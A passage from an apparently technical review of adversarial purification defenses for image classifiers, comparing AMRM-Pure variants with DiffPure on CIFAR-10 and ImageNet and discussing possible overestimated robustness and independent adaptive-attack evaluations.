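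Another version uses MaskDiT, which combines masking with a diffusion model. Both versions can also be fine-tuned with a classification loss on attacks against the whole defense, which amounts to adversarial training of the purifier.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50* | 42.20* | 77.51 | 30.15 |
| AMRM-Pure with MAE | 88.57 | 40.53 | 67.53 | 24.75 |
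| AMRM-Pure with MAE, fine-tuned | 90.09 | 45.15 | 78.85 | 29.48 |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 92.03 | 50.57 | 75.52 | 32.29 |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11 | 62.13 | 79.52 | 36.87 |

(Accuracy in percent, on 512 images per dataset. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *With a larger classifier.)

Plain MAE is the weakest purifier in the table. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy is 10 points lower than DiffPure's, and it is also less robust. The best results require both a diffusion model and adversarial fine-tuning, so we can learn little from them about masked reconstruction on its own. Still, reconstruction seems to help. When Dou and colleagues instead used the same MaskDiT network to add and remove noise, as DiffPure does, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.57% to 42.99%.

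Dou and colleagues also claim an advantage over adversarial training, based on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, their best version scored 75.83%, against 63.35% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. But they note that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of defenses based on diffusion models, and under their stronger attack the same version scores 62.13%, which removes the advantage. Matching adversarial training without the other network's million extra images would still be a good result. On ImageNet, their 36.87% is far below the 54.28% that MIMIR's ViT-B reached under AutoAttack, though the classifiers differ.

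Even the stronger attack may overestimate robustness. Each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Apart from clipping, the exact gradient would therefore be the same as if the purifier returned the image unchanged, which is what BPDA usually assumes. The two attacks should then be about equally strong, yet on CIFAR-10 the MAE version keeps 40.53% accuracy under the exact-gradient attack and 78.89% under BPDA. The exact-gradient attack may have used a smooth substitute for the sign function, or the BPDA attack may have had fewer steps, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, 40.53% is best read as an upper bound that could still be loose.

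The defense is slow, too. Purifying 32 ImageNet images with MAE takes 31.5 seconds on one data-center GPU, or about a second per image.

### Independent tests

Researchers who test their own defense have little incentive to break it, so outside evaluations matter. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen defenses, chosen before the results were known. For each one, the evaluators read the original paper for reasons the defense might fail and built an attack around them. They argue that no one can claim that a defense improves robustness without a strong evaluation of this kind.

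*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines defenses that run an optimization while classifying, as AMRM-Pure and Tsai and colleagues' repair method do. None of the defenses it tested was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed network, and some weakened the network they were supposed to protect and slowed it down.

Both evaluations came before De3, the frequency prompts and AMRM-Pure. The scores given here for those three methods all come from their developers. De3 would be the easiest to check, since its noise is simple and every step has a usable gradient. Attacking it at 4/255 with 200 steps and at least 20 draws per step would show how far its 33.70% score falls. The frequency prompts need an attack that targets the choice of cluster, and AMRM-Pure needs one with a smooth replacement for the sign function.
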